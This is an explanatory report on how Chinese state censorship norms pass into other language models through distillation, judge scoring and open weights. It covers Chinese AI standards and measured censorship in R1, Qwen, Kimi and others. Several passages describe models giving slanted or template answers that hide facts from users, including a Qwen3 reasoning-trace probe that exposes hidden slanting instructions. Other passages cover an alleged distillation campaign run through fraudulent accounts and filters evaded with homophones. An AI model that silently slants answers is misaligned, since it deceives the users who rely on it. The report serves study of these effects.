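# How state censorship and ideological norms pass from teacher and judge models into other language models

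## What does it mean for one model to pass a state's norms to another?

Some governments set rules, or state norms, about what large language models (the programs behind chatbots) may say on political subjects. China's rules are the most detailed. Its 2023 measures on generative AI require services to uphold "core socialist values", as Pan and Xu note in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Chinese developers train their models to comply, and several publish the finished models for anyone to use. Other developers then use those models to write training text for new models, to grade new models' answers, or as the starting point for further training. Each of these uses could pass the state's norms to the new model.

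DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, illustrates the kind of norms a model could pass on. R1 is a reasoning model, so it normally writes intermediate text, called a reasoning trace, before its final answer. In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) asked it for the historical context behind Taiwan's independence movement. The reasoning trace was empty, and the answer gave no history of the movement. It called Taiwan "an inalienable part of China's sacred territory since ancient times" and ended by looking forward to reunification under the Communist Party. When they asked about the historical significance of Tiananmen Square, the trace was again empty and R1 replied that it could not answer.

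A developer elsewhere might use R1 to help build a new model. Whether the new model makes the same speech about Taiwan depends on how R1 is used in its training.

### How a model learns what to say

In pre-training, the first stage, the developer runs a very large body of text through the model and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives a higher probability to the token (a word or piece of a word) that comes next. The pre-trained model has absorbed a lot of information but mostly continues whatever text it is given. Post-training then shapes how it answers. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies questions with example answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, each answer gets a score, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers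 more likely.

For mathematics, the scorer can be a simple rule that checks the result. No such rule exists for judging an answer about Taiwan, so developers use a reward model, a second model that predicts which answers people (or the developer) would prefer. R1's training used both. According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), one stage rewarded only accuracy, format and consistent language, and the last stage added model-based rewards for helpfulness and safety. A reward model is one kind of judge model, meaning any model that scores or compares answers to help train or test another model.

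Distillation means training a student model to imitate a teacher model. Usually the teacher answers a long list of questions and the student goes through supervised fine-tuning on the answers. For a question $x$ and a teacher's answer made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \dots$, training changes the student's weights $\theta$ so as to lower

$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the student gives high probability to each token the teacher wrote. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the answer is true or evasive. Developers with fuller access to the teacher can also train the student to match its probabilities for every possible next token, which conveys more per example. The practice is routine. DeepSeek itself used about 800,000 samples to distil R1 into six smaller models.

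R1 also has open weights: DeepSeek published the numbers themselves, so anyone can download the model, run it and train it further.

### The three channels

The most obvious way for R1 to pass norms to a new model is through the text it writes. If R1 writes the training answers and one of the questions concerns Taiwan, the speech about sacred territory goes into the student's training data, and the student learns to reproduce it, wording included. The student can also learn refusals and omissions this way, for example from an account of 1989 that leaves out the deaths. The choice of questions limits which norms the student sees. A developer who wants R1's skill at mathematics will collect mathematical answers, and these don't overtly contain anything about Taiwan.

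A judge passes on norms through its scores, without passing on any text. If a student writes two answers about Taiwan's independence movement, a short history and a restatement of Beijing's position, and the judge gives the history 3 points and the restatement 8, training makes the restatement more likely next time. Scores can only strengthen what the student already writes occasionally, so a judge can't supply a stock phrase that the student has no tendency to write. But a judge might have a broader effect than a teacher. By marking frank answers down slightly over many thousands of questions, it could shift the student's tone on a whole subject without leaving an offending sentence in the data for an auditor to find. This is possible in principle, but researchers have hardly tested learning from a judge's scores, whereas they have directly tested learning from a teacher's answers.

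A developer who starts from R1's weights inherits R1's norms by default, even if the new training data contains no questions about Taiwan. The developer has to act to remove them, since further training on medicine or programming might weaken them by accident or might leave them unchanged.

If Anthropic's account is right, one model has already been used as both teacher and judge. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses DeepSeek of running over 150,000 exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude through fraudulent accounts. Some allegedly had Claude grade answers as a reward model, and others had it write "censorship-safe alternatives" to questions about dissidents and party leaders. The account comes from a competitor, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, a commentary on the post, calls the extent of DeepSeek's use quite small.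 As the alleged requests illustrate, a teacher can be prompted to write text that follows a norm it doesn't hold, so a student's censorship is weak evidence that its teacher censored.

### Weights and filters

Much of what users of Chinese chatbots experience as censorship happens outside the model. Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues studied five services in *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services* (NDSS security symposium, February 2026): Baidu-Chat, DeepSeek, Doubao, Kimi and Qwen. In March 2025 they asked each service 80 sensitive questions in English, Simplified Chinese and Traditional Chinese, running the full set five times. They also decrypted the traffic to compare what the company's server sent with what the browser displayed.

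All five services can block a question on arrival, and can block an answer while the model is writing it or afterwards. When the researchers asked "Who is the leader of China?", Qwen's server sent a complete answer naming Xi Jinping, which a filter then replaced with a content warning in the browser. Kimi, DeepSeek and Baidu-Chat can also block after the web search that precedes an answer, and Baidu-Chat sometimes stops before the search returns anything. Of the 240 versions of the questions, Baidu-Chat blocked 186 at least once, Kimi 117, DeepSeek 88, Qwen 62 and Doubao 14.

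These filters resemble older keyword censorship. Four of the services (all but Baidu-Chat) blocked the same questions on arrival in every run. Only 29 of 349 blocks on answers recurred in all five runs, as would be expected if the filter reacts to particular words and the model phrases its answer differently each time. The researchers got past the input and output filters for every blocked question by using misspellings, homophones and agreed substitute words.

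A filter of this kind is code on the company's servers, so someone who downloads the weights doesn't receive it, and a judge that runs from downloaded weights scores answers without it. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, where a limit in the serving system applies only to the provider's own service, while a limit in the weights goes with every copy. Naseh and colleagues found that the downloaded version of Alibaba's QwQ-32B clearly refused only 13 of about 10,000 prompts that R1 had censored, while the official web version was much stricter. DeepSeek also separates the two layers, but for safety in general rather than politics specifically. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) rates the model's "inherent safety" as moderate and reports a higher level when the company's "risk control system" is added.

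Doubao's filter can still affect a student model in one way. When the filter cuts an answer off, it inserts an apology that looks like an ordinary reply. A developer who collected training answers from the chat window could collect the apology too, and training would then put the refusal in the student's own weights, even though the filter itself stays on ByteDance's servers.

Training puts norms into a model's weights, but not in a separate place where an engineer could delete them. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that post-training is not a removable filter on a neutral core, because it changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge. Ablove and colleagues also found such trained behaviour, although they treat it as anecdotal. DeepSeek's service, which ran the earlier model DeepSeek-V3, returned the same refusal sentence 36 times with no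 sign of a filter in the traffic, and R1 gave that exact sentence when asked about Tiananmen Square. Trained refusals in the five services were also less consistent than the input filters. A question that drew a trained refusal did so in about three out of five runs on average.

It is hard to distinguish a platform's blocks from the model's own refusals without access to the service's traffic. Liu and colleagues counted platform blocks as refusals and acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the two. Refusal rates from a chat service are therefore a poor guide to what its model could pass on to another.

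### Which answers count as censored

Nearly all commercial models refuse to help someone build a bomb. Naseh and colleagues call this global censorship, where the model under study and a set of reference models all refuse. In local censorship, the model under study refuses or distorts its answer while the reference models answer normally. They found that OpenAI's o3-mini-high also censored around 83% of an existing set of 1,156 prompts on Chinese Communist Party subjects, largely because many of the prompts were harmful requests with a Chinese political theme. So they built their own set by removing every prompt that o3-mini-high, GPT-4o or Llama-3-8B-Instruct flagged as unsafe, then keeping the remaining prompts that R1 censored, about 10,030 in all.

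A censored answer can take three forms, including a refusal, which openly declines to answer the question, and a template answer, which gives a stock statement of the official position, as R1 did on Taiwan. Template answers made up 97.3% of R1's censored answers in that set, so counting only refusals would have missed nearly all of them.

A slanted answer omits or softens facts in the state's favour. It is the hardest kind to catch because it is as fluent and responsive as any other answer. When Pan and Xu asked about internet censorship in China, one Chinese model said that the government "manages the Internet in accordance with the law" and didn't mention the Great Firewall, the system that blocks foreign sites. Ablove and colleagues asked Qwen five times why Qin Gang, the former foreign minister, lost his post. One answer described a normal rotation of officials, and the other four gave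 the official account of his dismissal and the reports of an affair.

Some cases are hard to classify. A Chinese model in Pan and Xu's study identified Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as a Japanese scientist. The model may have been trained to evade the question, or it may have seen little about him in censored Chinese text and made something up. The non-Chinese models in the study also got 6% to 10% of the questions completely wrong.

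A sceptic could object, with good reason, that every developer trains values into its models and that "local" only means "unlike the models this researcher chose". The reference models in *R1dacted* and in Pan and Xu's study are all American, and American models are not free of Chinese state influence. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) matched 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents in CulturaX, a public training set, to news that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It also found that commercial models describe China's leaders and institutions more favourably in Chinese than in English. Models from outside China also refuse political questions. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports very high refusal rates for the Russian models GigaChat and YandexGPT on Russian-language questions about political figures,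 and more refusals from Claude and GPT when the questions are in Chinese.

The choice of reference models can determine the result. Liu and colleagues found that the refusal gap between Chinese and American models was 18.4 percentage points wider on harmful political requests than on other harmful requests, a difference that could be due to chance with so few models. When they left GPT-4o and Gemini out of the American group, the difference was −0.9 points.

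"Local censorship" describes a difference between models, and that difference is real even though the sceptic is right that the reference models aren't a neutral baseline. Some comparisons don't need reference models. Liu and colleagues tested models with requests about lawful political activity that differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The Chinese-developed models refused more often when the setting was China than when it was a foreign or invented place.

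The most important comparison for showing transfer is between a student model before and after training. Suppose a model described the killings of June 1989 before training on R1's answers but declines to afterward, while a copy given the same training without R1's political answers still describes them. The norm has then passed from R1 to the student, whatever one thinks of GPT-4o.

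## What do state rules require, and how do they become training signals?

China's central rule on what a chatbot may say is a single article of a regulation. Standards committees have since turned that article into a list of risks and a set of tests, which each company has to turn into training data. How companies do this matters because the official texts do not specify which questions are sensitive.

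### From one article to 31 risks

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and six other government bodies issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* in July 2023. Article 4 requires providers and users to uphold the core socialist values, an official list of twelve ideals that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. It also bans content that incites subversion of state power, harms the national image or undermines national unity, along with terrorism, pornography and false information. Its other clauses cover discrimination, business misconduct, other people's rights, and accuracy.

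A company can't test a model against wording that general. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, made it more specific in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document published that February to support the Measures. In 2025, the State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, with the same English title. It took effect on 1 November 2025. Its drafters included DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Baidu, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the final text in May 2026.

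Both documents list the same 31 risks, in five groups that follow the clauses of Article 4. Eight are violations of core socialist values, nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as infringing intellectual property, and seven are harms to other people's rights, such as defamation. The last two are inaccurate answers and useless answers in services where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical information.

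Three of the eight risks under core socialist values are plainly political:

- inciting subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability

Three others (terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography) are subjects that developers elsewhere restrict too. The remaining two, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, could each cover political speech. CSET translated SAMR's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Data Annotation Safety Specifications* (2024), the draft of a companion standard, and explains in its introduction that "safety" there includes "censorship of content that criticizes Communist Party rule".

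The list of risks doesn't mention Tiananmen or Taiwan, so a company has to work out which answers would harm the national image or undermine national unity. The wording makes no exception for true statements, which can also harm the national image. This vagueness may be one reason the five services Ablove and colleagues tested blocked such different numbers of questions.

### The tests a model has to pass

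To check a model against the risks, a company builds a library of sensitive keywords and three banks of questions. SAMR gives these figures in the 2025 standard:

| What the company builds | Minimum size | Minimum coverage | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword library | 10,000 entries | 200 for each of the 8 risks under core socialist values, 100 for each of the 9 discrimination risks | None (the company uses it for checking and filtering) |
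| General test questions | 2,000 | 50 for each of those 17 risks, 20 for each of the other 14 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the 31 risks |
| Questions to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of the 17 risks | The model refuses at least 95% |
| Questions not to refuse | 500 | 20 for each of 13 topics | The model refuses at most 5% |

For the general test, the company draws at least 1,000 questions for people to mark and at least 1,000 to mark with keywords or classifiers. For refusals, it draws at least 300 from each bank. It should update the keyword library weekly and update the general questions and the questions to refuse monthly.

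The 90% mark applies to the model's own output. SAMR defines model-generated content as what the model produces directly, before any other processing, and TC260 used the same definition. As the rules are written, then, a company can't reach the mark by filtering out bad answers before users see them. It has to train the model to write answers that pass, which puts the norms in the weights.

A company also can't pass by making its model refuse everything about China. The 13 topics in the last bank include China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs". SAMR reserves refusal for questions that are obviously extreme or obviously try to draw out unlawful content, and requires an answer to everything else. So the model has to answer questions about Chinese history without harming the national image. When a question is awkward, the easiest way to do both is to state the official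 position, or to answer fluently and leave some facts out. This is an inference from the two tests together, and it fits R1's heavy use of template answers.

Each pass mark covers all the risks together, so a good score is weak evidence of how a model handles politics in particular. A bank of 2,000 general questions needs only 150 on the three plainly political risks. A model that failed all 150 and passed everything else would score about 92.5%, which is enough to pass. The bank of 500 questions that a model should refuse needs at least 60 on the same three risks. A model that answered all 60 and refused the rest would refuse only 88%, which is too few to pass. With the minimum number of political questions in each bank, the refusal test therefore constrains a model's political behaviour more than the general test does. The standard lets companies include many more political questions than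 the minimum.

### What changed between 2024 and 2025

The sizes and pass marks barely changed, but most of them became formally less binding. TC260 had put them in the body of its document and made the list of risks a binding ("normative") part of the text. SAMR moved the list and the test methods into appendices marked "for reference", but the main text still uses "shall" for the 90% mark.

SAMR also dropped two requirements from TC260's 2024 document. The first required a company that built its service on someone else's foundation model (a large general-purpose model that others adapt) to choose one already filed with the authorities. Without that clause, the final standard is looser about reusing other developers' models, although a regulator could still ask for a filed model during filing. The second banned training on information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws. Companies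 still have to filter whatever they collect.

The 2024 document already told companies to treat the safety of answers as a main measure of quality during training, and to fix problems found in service through fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. SAMR's most relevant addition is two examples of how to train for safety before release. A company can collect questions that make the model produce risky answers, use them to improve the model and then test it again. It can also build a dataset of approved answers to fine-tune the model on. The standard doesn't require the practice questions to differ from the test questions, so a model could pass partly because it has already seen the test, and it might behave quite differently on other questions.

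### Filtered data and text from other models

The rules also apply to pre-training data. Before collecting from a source (a website, a data supplier or an open dataset), a company must check a random sample. If more than 5% of the content contains any of the first 29 risks, which include all the political ones, the company must not use the source. It must check again after collection, with the same limit. Even if a source passes, the company must filter everything it keeps. In SAMR's reference method, people then check at least 4,000 items, of which at least 96% should be clean. In an automated check of at least a tenth of the data, 98% should be clean.

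The limit applies to whole sources, so it can remove harmless material. If a company decided that 6% of a foreign newspaper's articles harmed China's image, it would have to exclude the whole newspaper, including its football reports and recipes. A company that needs foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data. Foreign here means from outside the mainland, so it includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.

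Filtering on this scale could cause a model to lack facts as well as evade questions. Missing facts might explain the wrong answer about Liu Xiaobo in Pan and Xu's study.

A companion standard, SAMR's *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data* (GB/T 45652-2025), covers data written by another model. It took effect on the same day as the main standard. A company that collects text from a generative AI service must record the provider, the version, the time and an identifier for the data. If it trains on AI-generated text, it must also have a way to find and deal with hallucinations. SAMR also recommends checking that fine-tuning data, including distillation data, agrees with "human values" and ethics, but assessors treat this check as optional.

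In practice, these rules can keep a foreign teacher model's politically sensitive answers out of a Chinese student model's training data. Suppose a company in Beijing distils from an American model, and one of the answers is a frank account of June 1989. SAMR requires companies to filter fine-tuning data until it contains no known safety risks, so the company should remove that answer and keep the ones on algebra. The student could then learn mathematics from the teacher without learning its account of 1989. The company must also keep a record of providers and versions, which could help an auditor trace what a student learned from which teacher, but it doesn't have to publish that record.

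The 2024 draft of this standard, SAMR's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data*, required companies to look particularly for safety risks in AI-generated data and to record what they found. The final text relies on the general filter instead. It also adds the check for hallucinations and requires the provider's name, whereas the draft required only the version of the model or service and the time.

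### The people who write the approved answers

Annotators, who write and grade example answers, have their own standard, SAMR's *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification* (2025), or GB/T 45674-2025. It separates functional annotation, which teaches a model to do tasks, from safety annotation, which teaches it to answer safely.

Before they start work, annotators must complete a training course and pass an exam on laws and regulations, the annotation rules and how to recognise risks. One person writes or grades an answer and a different person reviews it. If annotators disagree, an arbitrator decides. A supervisor also checks samples of everyone's work. Every safety item must be approved by at least one reviewer, and if more than 5% of the safety items in a batch fail, the company must discard the batch.

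Two annotators might disagree about whether an answer on youth unemployment harms the national image. The finished dataset contains only the arbitrator's verdict, or no answer at all, so a model trained on it never learns that the case was debatable.

For risky questions, the company's rules must include explanations and examples that help annotators write what SAMR calls "positive guiding" answers, which avoid the risk while steering the user. SAMR recommends at least 200 safety items for each of the 31 risks, or 6,200 in total, and recommends that safety items make up at least 3% of all annotated data. The 2024 draft recommended 30% of fine-tuning annotation. The percentages have different bases, so the cut may not be tenfold, but the final recommendation is clearly less demanding.

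The standard's published examples of safety annotation avoid politics. In one, a user asks how to download pirated software. The approved answer declines, cites China's copyright law and suggests legal alternatives, while the rejected answer offers download links. Another concerns perpetual-motion machines. The example closest to politics is one of functional annotation, in which a tourist asks about Beijing and the approved answer lists Tiananmen among landmarks that it says have witnessed thousands of years of history. Annotators have to rely on their company's own rules for questions about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

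Companies may also use generative AI tools to help annotate data, provided that the tools comply with China's laws on generative AI services. Software may also check the finished annotations, with people then checking a sample. SAMR doesn't say which models qualify as tools, and it dropped the draft's preference for Chinese-made annotation platforms. Still, a model that has already passed the tests above would be a cautious choice. If companies choose such a model, one trained to follow the state's norms will help label the data for its successors, acting as a teacher or a judge inside China before any developer abroad downloads it.

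### How one risk becomes a training signal

On the risk of inciting separatism or undermining national unity, for example, SAMR's reference method calls for at least 50 general questions and 20 questions the model should refuse, but leaves the company to write them. One of the 50 might be the question Naseh and colleagues asked R1 about the historical context of Taiwan's independence movement.

An annotator then writes an approved answer, and a reviewer checks it. The annotation standard requires this review and rules for writing such answers, but the company decides what to say about Taiwan. The answer might resemble R1's speech about sacred territory. Supervised fine-tuning on that answer makes the model more likely to produce it. SAMR mentions such fine-tuning as an example of what a company may do during training, but does not require it.

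The next step uses comparisons. An annotator sees two answers to the same question, perhaps the approved statement $y^+$ and a short factual history $y^-$, and marks the statement as better. SAMR calls this preference annotation. A note to the definition explains that reinforcement learning or a similar method then makes the model less likely to write answers like the rejected one. In many systems a reward model comes in between. For the question $x$, it gives each answer a score $r$, and training adjusts it to lower

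$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If the statement scores one point above the history, the loss is about 0.31. If the gap grows to three points, the loss falls to about 0.05. The reward model therefore learns to score the official statement well above the history, and it can apply the same preference to answers that no annotator has seen.

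The standards don't mention reward models, so I'm inferring the role of these models from how developers usually use preference data. DeepSeek says it used a safety reward for R1, but that doesn't show the reward scored answers about Taiwan.

Companies also need a classifier that covers all 31 risks. SAMR says the classifier is for filtering training data and assessing answers, which makes it a guard model in this report's terms. A company could easily use the classifier's verdicts as a training reward, but the standards don't call for this.

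Finally, the company tests the model against the question banks. If the model fails, the company can write more examples and train it again. The official documents describe the tests in full, but the path from a political risk to a particular political answer has to be inferred. R1's behaviour is consistent with that path but doesn't prove it. The 2025 standard can't explain R1, because only the 2024 document was in force when DeepSeek released the model. Pre-training could also be the source of the speech about Taiwan, since Waight and colleagues found Chinese state news in public training data. But R1 gave the speech after an empty reasoning trace, and a model that normally reasons first has probably learned to skip that step in post-training.

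### What is binding, and where

The Interim Measures are binding. Regulators can warn a provider that breaks them, order corrections and, in serious cases, suspend its service. The standards are formally voluntary, and the "T" in GB/T marks a national standard as recommended. A company that wants to comply with a standard must meet the provisions worded with "shall", while those worded with "should" are advice. TC260 stated in 2024 that failing to follow the advice would not affect the overall result of an assessment.

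However, "recommended" understates the pressure on companies. Under the Measures, a service that can influence public opinion has to go through a security assessment and file with the authorities. TC260 told companies to use its assessment method when they filed and to submit the report. If a company did the assessment itself, its legal representative and the people responsible for safety and legal compliance had to sign. SAMR likewise describes the 2025 standard as support for filing, testing and evaluation. A company that ignored the voluntary text would have to persuade the regulator in some other way.

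CSET is unsure how far the authorities can enforce the stricter parts of the rules, "given the cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" in the Chinese industry. That comment directly follows a passage on personal data and copyright, so it may not apply equally to the political tests. A regulator can find a forbidden answer about Taiwan by asking one question, whereas proving that a company had consent for every personal detail in its training data would take a long investigation.

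The rules apply to services for the public in mainland China. TC260 includes that limit in its definition of a service. SAMR's definition includes only the words "to the public", but the limit remains in the Interim Measures. Both standards define a provider as someone who offers a service through an interface, such as a chat window or an API. A company that uploads weights for people abroad to download doesn't obviously fit that definition, and the standards don't require exported models to pass the tests. But if the company publishes the same weights that it trained for its domestic service, the exported model will still carry the norms.

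The 2025 standard covers models that run on a user's own device, such as a phone. The provider must include a security module that checks answers against a keyword library and updates the library online. That duty applies to the provider's own service. These rules do not require a developer abroad who downloads open weights to add the module or keep the trained norms, unless the developer offers a service to the public in China.

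### How American and Russian rules compare

The United States has a federal rule on the ideology of language models, but it covers only government purchases. Under President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, signed in July 2025, models that federal agencies buy should be truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into the answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology it opposes, so its idea of neutrality has a political direction.

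The order does not bind companies that sell nothing to the federal government. A vendor that breaks the terms can lose its contract and may have to pay for the model's removal, but it can go on selling the same model to everyone else. The order contains no list of forbidden subjects or bank of questions to refuse, and it lets vendors show compliance by disclosing material such as evaluations and system prompts (the standing instructions a model receives). It could still affect private users, because a vendor that wants federal contracts may prefer to train one model for all its customers. Private customers would then get the federal version by default, much as developers abroad get the norms built into Chinese model weights.

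For Russia, the evidence is about model behavior. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* recorded refusals by GigaChat and YandexGPT, but these don't show whether a law, an official request or the companies' own caution led to them, or whether they come from the weights or a filter. Russia's general speech laws, including the 2022 penalties for "discrediting" the armed forces, give companies a reason to be careful. However, these laws cover what people publish and don't specify how to train a model or what share of questions it should refuse.

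## How strongly do the source models enforce these norms?

A new model can inherit only as much censorship as its source model has. Censorship varies widely by model, language and kind of request among the Chinese models that other developers use as teachers, judges or starting weights. Tests of open weights are the most useful here because they exclude the filters that chat services add.

### What R1 censors

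To find out what R1 censors, Naseh and colleagues collected 1,965 articles that Chinese censors had deleted from the internet. The articles came from an archive kept by China Digital Times, an independent news organisation. The researchers used the site's material to draw up 96 categories of sensitive people, events and subjects, and GPT-4o wrote 1,164 questions about them. They also searched two collections of Twitter and Reddit posts, each with about 85 million entries, for questions people had asked on the same subjects.

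Filtering reduced these questions to about 10,030 English prompts. People wrote nine-tenths of the prompts, and R1 refused only 2.7% of the full set and gave template answers to the rest.

The set includes only prompts that R1 censored, so it shows what R1's censorship looks like but not how often users encounter it. Someone who asks R1 for recipes or help with a spreadsheet may never see it.

The set gives some indication of how often R1 censors questions on sensitive subjects. GPT-4o wrote 1,164 such questions, and about 1,033 of them are in the set, making up 10.3% of its prompts. R1 must therefore have censored at least about 89% of the questions GPT-4o wrote.

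A separate test gave a similar result. GPT-4.1 wrote 30 new questions for each of the 96 categories, and this time the researchers kept them all, whether or not R1 censored them. R1 censored every question in 66 categories and more than 90% of the questions in 86. The lowest rates were for the Dalai Lama (77%), a category that combines smog with the case of Lei Yang, who died in police custody in 2016 (73%), and the Great Leap Forward (67%). The Communist Party officially regards the Great Leap Forward as a mistake, which might explain why R1 censors it less. Because the categories came from material censored in China, these rates apply to sensitive subjects, not to questions about China in general.

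By contrast, the researchers saw no evidence of censorship when they asked R1 to summarise and translate the deleted articles, which GPT-4o had first put into English, and 55 Wikipedia pages on sensitive subjects. A developer who collects R1's answers to questions about Taiwan would therefore get the official position, but might not get it from R1's summaries of articles about Taiwan. However, a summary can leave out an awkward fact without looking censored, and the study gives no count of omissions.

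The researchers also had GPT-4o translate all 10,030 prompts into three other languages. R1 censored 99.57% of them in Chinese, 81.34% in Korean and 61.16% in Farsi. The English figure is 100% by construction, because the researchers picked prompts that R1 censored in English, so these results don't show that R1 censors English more heavily than Korean. The Chinese result is more informative, because the prompts weren't picked for how R1 treats them in Chinese and it still censored nearly all of them. R1 censored most of the prompts even in Farsi, which DeepSeek is unlikely to have concentrated on, so the censorship can't depend only on particular English or Chinese words.

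### The gap between V3 and R1

DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model from December 2024, censored far fewer of the same prompts. It gave template answers to 1,296 of them (12.92%) and refused 48 (0.48%), mostly about the Tiananmen killings.

DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same pre-trained model, so a difference in pre-training can't explain the gap. Most likely, R1's post-training made the official answers much more common. Part of the gap comes from testing both models on prompts chosen because R1 censors them, which automatically puts R1 at 100%. But R1 also censored more than 90% of the new questions in most categories, so the choice of prompts probably explains only a small part of the gap.

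This doesn't prove that DeepSeek deliberately added political examples when it trained R1. The safety reward in R1's last training stage could have had the same effect if it favoured cautious answers and R1 extended that caution to anything resembling a sensitive question. The test conditions also differed. Naseh and colleagues used V3 through Microsoft's Azure service, whose settings could have affected the answers. R1's censored answers are also easy to recognise because they follow an empty reasoning trace, whereas V3 writes no trace, so the researchers had to identify its template answers from the content alone.

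The models may still have learned the wording in pre-training. V3 produced official statements on more than a thousand prompts, which suggests that both models could reproduce the official position well and that R1 had learned to do so far more readily than V3.

### Chinese and other models on the same questions

Pan and Xu compared four Chinese models with five American ones on 145 questions about Chinese politics. They took the subjects from Human Rights Watch reports, Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked individually, and events that China had censored on social media. They asked most of the models each question 100 times, in separate conversations.

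In Chinese, Baichuan refused to answer 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8%. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers (Baichuan's averaged 172 characters), even when Pan and Xu left out the refusals.

The results on accuracy are more mixed. DeepSeek got about 22% of the questions completely wrong, but Baichuan and ChatGLM got only 8.3% wrong, about the same as the GPT models. Some wrong answers rejected the question's premise. When Pan and Xu asked about Wei Jingsheng, a well-known democracy activist, one Chinese model replied that no official information in China identified him as one.

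Pan and Xu counted refusals by looking for phrases such as "sorry" and "I cannot" in answers of limited length. R1's speech about Taiwan contains no apology, so this method would miss it. DeepSeek's 36% refusal rate therefore probably underestimates how often it censored its answers.

Two comparisons suggest that the refusals are political rather than a result of weaker technology or different training text. The gap between the Chinese and American models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive questions. All the models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was smaller than the gap between the two groups. If Chinese-language training text were the main cause, switching to English should have removed more of that gap.

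Pan and Xu don't claim to have shown that regulation caused the refusals. The version of ChatGLM they tested, which refused least, predates the Interim Measures that took effect in August 2023, but it also came from a university, which might explain its openness. Three of the four Chinese models date from 2023, and the researchers reached the models through APIs, where a company can still filter. The study is therefore good evidence that Chinese models treat political questions differently, but weaker evidence about the weights that developers download today.

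### The US government's tests

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested several Chinese models for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. The US government has an interest in the result. President Trump's AI Action Plan required CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and specifically their alignment with state narratives, according to the South China Morning Post's *Chinese AI models deemed a security risk by new US government report*. When CAISI published its evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as a comparison of "American vs. adversary AI" and announced that American AI "dominates". One party to the rivalry chose the questions and decided which statements were misleading, though that doesn't make the measurements wrong.

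CAISI compared DeepSeek's R1, V3.1 and R1-0528 (a May 2025 update of R1) with four American models. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many "inaccurate and misleading" Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rates were fairly low, at least for V3.1, which agreed with such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

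That November, CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. For each question, CAISI listed party talking points and measured the share that the model's answer agreed with. It reports that this share averaged about 26% in Chinese and 7% in English, and was very low in Spanish and Arabic. R1-0528, which CAISI calls the most censored Chinese model it has tested, scored about the same as Kimi in Chinese. CAISI had enlarged the set of questions since September, so Kimi's 26% can't be compared with V3.1's 12%.

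The score of 26% is consistent with the near-total censorship in the R1 study because the two tests measure different things. Naseh and colleagues checked whether an answer was censored at all, while CAISI measured how many of the party's points an answer supported. On CAISI's test, an answer that repeated one point out of four would score 25%, and a refusal might score zero.

Other tests find much higher rates. Lin and Sadeghi (2025), in *Chinese AI Models Register a 60 Percent Fail Rate in NewsGuard Audit*, found that five Chinese chatbots failed to give accurate information 60% of the time when asked about false claims that Beijing promotes. A percentage from any of these tests is hard to interpret without knowing the questions asked. NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sources, tested claims it already knew Beijing was spreading, so a high rate is unsurprising. It also treated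 "Taiwan is a part of China" as a false claim, although that is a dispute over sovereignty as well as a question of fact.

### Slanted answers in Qwen

Alibaba's Qwen models appear much less censored if you count only refusals. QwQ-32B, for example, openly refused almost none of the prompts in the R1 set, but that doesn't show whether the answers it gave were frank.

*The Central Military Commission on AI in the Army*, a newsletter issue from the research group China Media Project, describes how Colville tested a Qwen3 model for slant by writing the opening of its reasoning trace. He asked the model about China's international reputation. The opening he wrote referred to the model's "fine-tuning knowledge about what to say about China" and introduced a numbered list. The model continued with instructions to keep the answer "positive and constructive", focus on China's achievements and avoid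 criticism. Its answer contained nothing negative. Colville repeated the test several times and got the same list. When he replaced China with the United States, Kenya or Belgium, the instructions were to give a "neutral and objective" answer instead.

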